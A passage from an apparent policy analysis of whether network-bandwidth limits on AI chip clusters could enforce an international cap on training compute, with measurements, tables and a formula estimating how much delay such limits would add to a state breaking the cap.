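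Traffic between the nodes averaged about 1–3 GB/s during training and about 10 KB/s during text inference, roughly 100,000 times less. The image and video generators also stayed below 1 MB/s, apart from a burst when each model first loaded. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that alerts for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s, or for more than 2 GB in an hour, would catch the training runs without flagging ordinary inference. They also say a hard limit of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

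The tests show that the two kinds of traffic are easy to tell apart on a very small cluster. Large developers often spread inference over dozens of GPUs and combine several kinds of parallelism, which the tests did not cover. The A100s had no NVLink, and ordinary Ethernet connected the nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation, or the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time. The ratio of 100,000 also depends on how heavily users load the cluster, and the tests used a light load of half a request per second.

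The prototype cannot serve as treaty verification because the developer's own machines take the measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see it as a way for companies to build confidence within one country, and say that a version for use between governments needs much stronger security.

### How the limits compare with the H800's

| Link or limit | Applies to | Speed in one direction | Speed per GPU |
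|---|---|---|---|
| H100's NVLink | One GPU | 450 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H800's NVLink | One GPU | 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| DeepSeek's inter-node network | Eight GPUs | 400 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit | One node, here eight GPUs | 1 MB/s | 125 KB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's limit | A pod of 128 GPUs | 125 KB/s | about 1 KB/s |

The export rule led Nvidia to cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth by a factor of 2.25. A limit of 1 MB/s per node would cut the bandwidth of DeepSeek's inter-node network by a factor of 400,000. Scher and Thiergart's limit would cut the bandwidth per GPU by a factor of about 50 million.

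DeepSeek's methods for cutting traffic could not make up for the 1 MB/s limit. Even with them, each node sent 120 GB/s, about 120,000 times the limit. At 1 MB/s, a node would need 15 days to send the gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model once, while DeepSeek's cluster completed a whole training step in 20 seconds.

V3 would not fit inside a single pod either, because DeepSeek spread each copy of the model over 1,024 GPUs, eight times as many as a 128-chip pod holds.

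A pod can still train smaller models by itself. At the per-chip speed of V3's training run, 128 H800s would do about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, or 3.5% of V3's total. They would reach 10²² operations in a little over two days. Monitoring would begin at that level under the draft treaty that proposes capping training compute. An agreement with a threshold that low would therefore need much smaller pods or some other control on what happens inside them.

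Interconnect limits are also less effective against reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. DeepSeek used only four pods' worth of chips for that stage of R1's training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would prevent this kind of training, or training that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits would have a similar weakness if developers came to spend most of their computation on generating training data.

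### Training that rarely synchronizes

The strongest objection to these limits is that copies of a model don't have to exchange gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy on different text for perhaps 100 or 500 steps. The groups then average their changes and continue training from the result. Averaging every 100 steps cuts the traffic between groups about a hundredfold. Researchers can also compress the data the groups exchange.

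The copies may drift apart between exchanges, so that the same amount of computation produces a worse model. Scher and Thiergart collected the results published by late 2024. On a model with 150 million parameters, DiLoCo performed about as well as ordinary training when the groups synchronized every 500 steps. An open-source version with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than ordinary training with the same total computation when it synchronized every 125 steps, and worse still when it synchronized every 500. Another research team used similar methods with 7 billion parameters but does not appear to have compared runs with equal computation.

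Since then, according to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. He takes this from another survey and does not say how much efficiency the training lost. DeepSeek-V3 has 67 times as many parameters and Kimi K2 about 100 times as many, so training a model of either size this way would be a large step beyond these examples.

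| Model size (parameters) | How the groups communicated | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Every 500 steps | Little or none |
| 1.1 billion | Every 125 steps | Slight |
| 1.1 billion | Every 500 steps | Larger than at 125 steps |
| 7 billion | Similar method | No comparison at equal computation |
| Up to 10 billion | Ordinary internet connections | Not given |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their own cluster, synchronizing the two nodes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and they report that the model continued to make progress. The exchanges still triggered the alerts, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s, far above the 10 KB/s of text inference. At a hard limit of 1 MB/s, moving 100 GB would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run, which sent 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, would have lasted about an hour and a half. In this small test, that limit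 would have made even the low-communication run take roughly 20 times as long as unrestricted training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the long-term usefulness of fixed sets is "increasingly questionable". It cites DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for training about a hundredfold and produced a model of comparable quality. It proposes using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

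That result is more damaging to some limits than to others. A hundredfold reduction would cut the traffic from a pod training Llama 3.1 405B from 131 GB/s to about 1.3 GB/s. A limit of 1 GB/s per pod would then barely slow the run, but the traffic would still be about 1,300 times a limit of 1 MB/s and 10,000 times a limit of 125 KB/s.

Scher and Thiergart allowed for further progress when they chose 125 KB/s. They assumed that developers could synchronize 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time, which would cut traffic ten-thousandfold, to about 13 MB/s per pod. Their limit is about 100 times lower than that, which is the basis for the estimate that training would take 100 times as long. That estimate applies to a developer who already uses very efficient methods, and the limit would slow ordinary training much more.

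By the same arithmetic, the looser limits proposed in 2026 would slow training less. The low-communication run would take about 13 times as long at 1 MB/s and about ten times as long at 10 megabits per second. Raising the limit to allow faster inference would reduce the slowdown further.

Scher and Thiergart call the ten-thousandfold allowance a large source of error. They multiplied the two savings, although the compression result came from fine-tuning and nobody they cite had combined both methods at the size of Llama. The limits would be more effective than they estimate if the savings don't combine fully, and less effective if researchers find larger savings.

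Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to eliminate the gap in size between gradients and tokens, but they expect the limits to need changing over time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin agree that current training methods can still be distinguished from inference and that future ones might not be. Ansari says no quantitative analysis has found a limit that would prevent frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing.

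A limit set in network equipment is easy to change, which helps if training methods improve or if the parties later decide that large training runs are safe. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this also makes the agreement very easy to break. A government that decided to leave could restore the fast connections by changing the switches or plugging in new cables. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo, but would take years to introduce because manufacturers would first have to design and sell the chips.

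## How much delay interconnect limits would add to breakout

A state that breaks a compute cap under an interconnect limit can train on the slow links, restore the fast ones, or do both at once. The delay depends on how long the training run would take at full bandwidth (T0), the factor by which the slow links lengthen it (k), and how long the state needs to restore full bandwidth (R). No published study seems to combine the three, so the estimates below are simple arithmetic on assumed inputs.

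### The formula

Suppose the state starts training on the slowed links as soon as it breaks the cap and works on restoring them at the same time. Each day on slow links completes 1/k of a full-speed day's work. After R days the state has done R/k days' worth of work, and it does the remaining T0 − R/k at full speed. The whole run takes

R + T0 − R/k = T0 + (1 − 1/k) × R

so the delay is (1 − 1/k) × R. If restoring the links takes longer than k × T0, the run finishes on slow links first. It then takes k × T0, and the delay is (k − 1) × T0, which equals (1 − 1/k) × k × T0. One formula covers both cases:

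D = (1 − 1/k) × min(R, k × T0)

The table applies it to two runs. One takes 60 days at full bandwidth, slightly longer than DeepSeek-V3's run. The other takes 145 days, the time 100,000 H100-class chips need to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations if each sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Values of k from 1.1 to 1.3 represent a mild limit fixed in the chip, like the H800's. A k of 100 represents a severe limit on the whole cluster, the target that Scher and Thiergart set.

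| Run at full bandwidth | k | Delay if R is 30 days | Delay if R is 180 days | Delay if the links are never restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.1 | 3 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 7 days | 18 days | 18 days |
| 60 days | 100 | 30 days | 178 days | 16 years |
| 145 days | 1.1 | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| 145 days | 1.3 | 7 days | 42 days | 43 days |
| 145 days | 100 | 30 days | 178 days | 39 years |

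The mild limit adds between three days and six weeks. Its delay cannot exceed (k − 1) × T0, so a state with H800-like chips would probably not replace them before training.

Under the severe limit, the delay is almost equal to R, whatever the length of the run. Training during the restoration hardly helps, because 180 days on the slow links complete less than two days' worth of work at full speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a cheating state could train for longer, but they do not consider this a major concern at a 100-fold slowdown, for the reason shown in the last column.

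Once a slowdown is severe, its exact size matters little. With k = 10 instead of 100, a 180-day restoration still delays either run by 162 days. Negotiators could therefore loosen a severe limit this much, for example to leave room for busy inference servers, and lose about two weeks of delay.

### How growth in computing power changes the delay

Growth in a state's computing power shortens the delay from one kind of limit but not the other. If that power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows sixteenfold in two years and the 60-day run takes less than four days. The longest possible delay then falls from 18 days to about one at k = 1.3, but stays at 178 days at k = 100 and R = 180 days. A faster cluster doesn't make the cables quicker to reinstall, and if anything, a larger cluster has more of them.

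In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time two years into a pause is 5.74 months, below the 6.89 months that voluntary cooperation requires. If the delay simply added to the catch-up time, 178 days would raise it to about 11.6 months. The 18 days that the mild limit adds at the start of the pause would raise it only to 6.3 months, still below the requirement. This is a crude way to use the model, which describes progress in AI research over many months, not a single training run.

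### How long the links take to restore

The best evidence on restoration time comes from companies building new clusters. NVIDIA (2024) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started training on its Colossus cluster in Memphis 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. The whole project, including the building, took 122 days and produced a system of 100,000 GPUs.

The 19 days could be too low or too high as an estimate of R. The figure could be too low because xAI had ordered its equipment beforehand and may have begun training with only a small part of the cluster connected. NVIDIA, which sold xAI both the GPUs and the network, doesn't say how many GPUs were connected at that point. The figure could be too high because xAI also had to install the servers, while a state under an interconnect limit would already have its chips in place, with power and cooling.

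A cluster also needs more work after it is wired. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how the AI company set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers, joined by 320 InfiniBand switches and more than 12,000 connections. A design error split the top layer of the network into eight unconnected parts, and the data centre's staff had to rewire it. Many ports then failed intermittently, but only under load. Imbue eventually found the bad ones by sending as much data as possible through every port at once, which temporarily crashed some of the switches.

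Imbue doesn't say how long the network took to set up. The whole project, including training a 70-billion-parameter model, lasted a few months. About 10% of the servers failed to start at first, mostly because of physical faults. A state restoring links between working servers would avoid much of that trouble.

A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same ratios would have about 7,800 switches and 300,000 connections. If each connection took a technician ten minutes to plug in and check, the job would take 50,000 working hours, or about two weeks for 500 people. The ten minutes is a guess, and finding faults could easily take longer than plugging in cables. Restoration in one to three months seems reasonable for a state that has the equipment and has planned the work.

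The state can also start training before the whole network works, as Imbue did when it trained on 100 to 200 servers at a time while repairing its network. Suppose a state reconnects its cluster at a steady rate over R days and adds each part to the training run as it becomes ready. By day R it has done half the work a full cluster would have done, so the delay is R/2 instead of R. For the 145-day run and a 180-day restoration, that is 90 days. The 60-day run would finish on day 147, before the restoration was complete, with a delay of 87 days. Restoring links in stages can therefore roughly halve the delays in the table for the severe limit.

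Some of the restoration may also add no delay. A state that needs two months to gather chips or prepare data can reconnect its network during that time, so the limit adds only the restoration time left after those two months.

### Cables, switches and silicon

R depends mostly on what form the limit takes. The times in the table are rough judgements, and only those for reinstalling stored equipment are supported by experience at Colossus and Imbue.

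| Form of the limit | What the state has to do | Rough value of R |
|---|---|---|
| A speed setting on an approved switch | Change the setting | Hours to days |
| Cables and switches removed and stored nearby | Reinstall and test them | One to three months |
| Cables and switches destroyed or held abroad | Buy or make new ones, then install them | Several months, or one to three with a hidden stock |
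| A limit built into the chips | Replace the chips or defeat their protection | Probably a year or more |

According to the formula, the two-speed switch that Scher and Thiergart propose would add almost no delay. It is useful as a warning, because inspectors could see the change. An agreement that relies on it needs other parties who can respond in less time than the training run takes.

Removing the equipment would add real delay, provided the state could not replace it quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes networking equipment in its definition of AI hardware, along with chips, power supplies and cooling equipment. That would give the parties a basis for tracking switches and cables. These would be harder to track than chips, since ordinary data centres use fast switches too.

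A state could also make do with worse networking equipment. NVIDIA says its Ethernet network at Colossus delivers 95% of the theoretical data throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. If those figures are right, transfers would take about 1.6 times as long on standard Ethernet, and training would slow by less than that wherever some transfers happen during computation. NVIDIA is comparing its own product with the alternative, but even standard Ethernet would turn a severe interconnect limit into a mild one.

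A state that leaves an agreement lawfully could have the equipment ready by the day it becomes free to use it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare. The paper cites Epoch AI's figures of about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale. It also finds that a four-month notice period for withdrawal would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Those build times are a fair guide to R only if a state has to start from an empty site, since reconnecting existing chips should be quicker.

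A limit built into the chips is the hardest to undo. The H800 had such a limit, but it was mild, so its long restoration time added little delay. A severe built-in limit, such as a fixed set, would combine a high k with a long R and produce the largest delay, but only for chips that manufacturers have not yet made.

### Buying back the lost time with more chips

The formula for training time, T = C / (N × P × u), suggests that a state could easily offset a mild interconnect limit by adding chips. If slow links reduce utilization by a factor of k, the state needs k times as many chips to keep training time the same. For the 100,000-chip run, that means 10,000 to 30,000 more chips. At Gan's rate of growth, normal purchases would supply them in about 25 days to ten weeks. During a breakout, the state could also reassign chips that run finished models for users.

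Larger clusters usually get less out of each chip. When Meta doubled its cluster for Llama 3.1 from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, the speed of each GPU fell by 7%. A state facing k = 1.3 might therefore need somewhat more than 30% extra chips to compensate, which would raise the cost of training but not make it infeasible.

Extra chips help much less against the severe limit. Adding pods lets each one process less text before an exchange, but it doesn't shorten the exchange, because each pod still has to send and receive a full set of gradients over its own slow link. Even if performance did scale with the number of chips, offsetting k = 100 for a 100,000-chip run would take ten million chips.

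### Preparing the software in advance

The values of k from 1.1 to 1.3 assume that the state's software limits the slowdown from communication about as well as DeepSeek's did. A state starting without such software would have a larger k or need months of engineering before the run.

A state could do that work before breaking the cap. DeepSeek has published its methods and much of its code, and repeating the smaller tests that Zhao and colleagues ran before V3 would give the state practice that takes little compute. One of the largest of those tests, on a model with about 230 billion parameters, takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations (155 billion operations per token for 0.9 trillion tokens). The draft agreement would allow training up to 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring from 10²², so a state could run the same tests openly and call them research into efficiency. Software for moving tokens between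 experts is also useful for inference, so developing it wouldn't be suspicious in itself.

Preparation is less useful if the state plans to remove the limit, because the only software it would then need is for fast links, which every large developer already has. It can still draw up plans, train technicians and stock spare parts. Practising reconnecting part of its cluster during permitted maintenance could cut R substantially.

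### Low-communication training

The severe limit looks strong only while k stays high, and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo aim to reduce k. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates large runs that use such methods to test whether a developer could avoid registering a large cluster by training on many small nodes. Each node has the computing power of at most about 16 H100s, and home-broadband links of 100 megabits per second connect them.

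The simulator multiplies several losses, each estimated from published experiments:

- Averaging less often lets the copies of the model drift apart. With H training steps between exchanges, the efficiency is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters.
- Compressing the exchanged data 150-fold costs about 1%. Rahman bases this on Covenant-72B, a model trained across separate sites with 146-fold compression.
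- Averaging many copies trained on different text works less well than training one. This is usually the largest loss, and it leaves an efficiency of between 0.15 and 0.90.

The slowdown factor, which is how much longer the same chips take when scattered than when in one cluster, is roughly the inverse of the combined efficiency. Rahman also includes a penalty for model size, because small nodes can't hold a model of the best size for the amount of computation. The developer instead trains a smaller model for too long and gets a worse result.

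| Target amount of computation | Number of nodes | Implied k | Implied k with the model-size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3's | 7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 34 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4's (estimated) | 101 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B's | 625 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4,706 | 2.5 | 12 |

The scenarios allow up to two years of training. The hardware would cost about $6.3 million for the V3-sized run and $3.8 billion for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The last row is not directly comparable with the one above it, because its set-up spreads each copy of the model over two nodes and exchanges data every 3 steps instead of every 19.

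These results show that ordinary internet speeds do little to prevent a training run the size of V3's. The results don't apply directly to the limits proposed for agreements, because Rahman's nodes have about 780 KB/s for each H100-equivalent, roughly 800 times what Scher and Thiergart would allow.

His formulas can be applied to the tighter limit, though only by extrapolating a long way. A 128-chip pod training a model of Llama's size has 810 GB of gradients to send, or 5.4 GB after 150-fold compression, which takes 12 hours at 125 KB/s. If a training step takes 6.2 seconds, as Meta's did, the pod would do about 7,000 steps between exchanges. The formula for infrequent averaging then gives an efficiency of 0.81, and including the other two losses brings total efficiency to between 0.12 and 0.72. That implies a k between 1.4 and 8, whereas Scher and Thiergart aimed for 100.

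For the 60-day run with a 180-day restoration, those values give a delay of 23 to 158 days, compared with 178 days. A delay at the upper end is still a serious obstacle, while one at the lower end is about as weak an obstacle as the H800's link limit.

Rahman's simulated runs exchange data every 3 to 19 steps, so a formula that is reasonable there may fail badly when exchanges are 7,000 steps apart. In the 1.1-billion-parameter experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, results were already clearly worse with exchanges every 500 steps than every 125. Nobody has shown a large model training well when its copies average their changes only twice a day. But the calculation shows that Scher and Thiergart's figure of 100 depends on how rarely developers can exchange data, a limit that comes from training methods, not physics.

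If k is only about 2 to 4, the state also gains from starting early. Six months of training on slow links at k = 4 does as much work as 45 days at full speed. If the state can hide that training, it will have finished three quarters of the 60-day run before it starts recabling. At k = 100, the same six months would complete less than two days of full-speed work.

### Breaking the cap with a smaller run

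The delays in the table are for training runs of a given size. A state might instead train a smaller model more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with V3, which outscored Llama 3.1 405B on most tests despite being trained with a tenth of the computation. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the computation needed to reach a dangerous level may fall over time, which would weaken any limit aimed at large runs.

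If the 60-day run shrank to six days, a mild limit would add less than two days. The severe limit with k = 100 would still add 178 days if restoring the fast links took 180 days, because even the six-day run would take 600 days on slow links. With k = 10, however, the delay would fall from 162 days to 54, because the state could finish on slow links before it had restored the fast ones. The main argument against loosening a severe limit is that going from k = 100 to k = 10 would shorten the delay by about two weeks for the 60-day run but by about four months for the six-day run.

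A run that fits inside one pod avoids the limit. At the speed of V3's training run, 128 H800s would need almost two and a half years to match its total computation. A GB200 has 2.5 times the H800's peak speed, so 128 of them at the same utilization would need just under a year. Their combined memory of about 24 TB would also hold V3's parameters, gradients and running averages, which take up about 8 TB. An agreement would therefore have to allow only smaller pods as chips improve. Rahman recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed, since memory restricts the size of model each node can train.

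### The gap between Chinese and American models

The lag between Chinese and American frontier models might offer a rough check on these estimates, because Chinese developers have worked under export controls since 2022. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, beat GPT-4o from May 2024 on most tests and lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 on most, which puts it two to seven months behind. Gan's six-month lag falls in that range, but it is an illustrative assumption he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

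A gap of months is much longer than the five to 17 days that slow links probably added to V3's final run. The comparison doesn't confirm that the delay was small, though, because slow links could also have held back the many experiments before the run, and the two groups of developers differ in many other ways. Chinese companies have had fewer chips in total, which DeepSeek gave as a reason for the gap when it released V3.2. The gap between more recent models is even weaker evidence about links, since US rules dropped their link-speed threshold in October 2023 and several Chinese models of 2026 appear to have been trained on Blackwell chips.

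Interconnect limits could cause a longer delay than the current gap between companies, because followers also learn from leaders. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leading country and 19% from its own research. These shares follow from Gan's assumptions, not from measurement, but if they are even roughly right, the spread of ideas could hide a considerable delay caused by hardware. A state that broke a cap everyone else still obeyed would have no advancing frontier to learn from, so its delay would depend much more on its own chips and cables than the gap between today's companies does.
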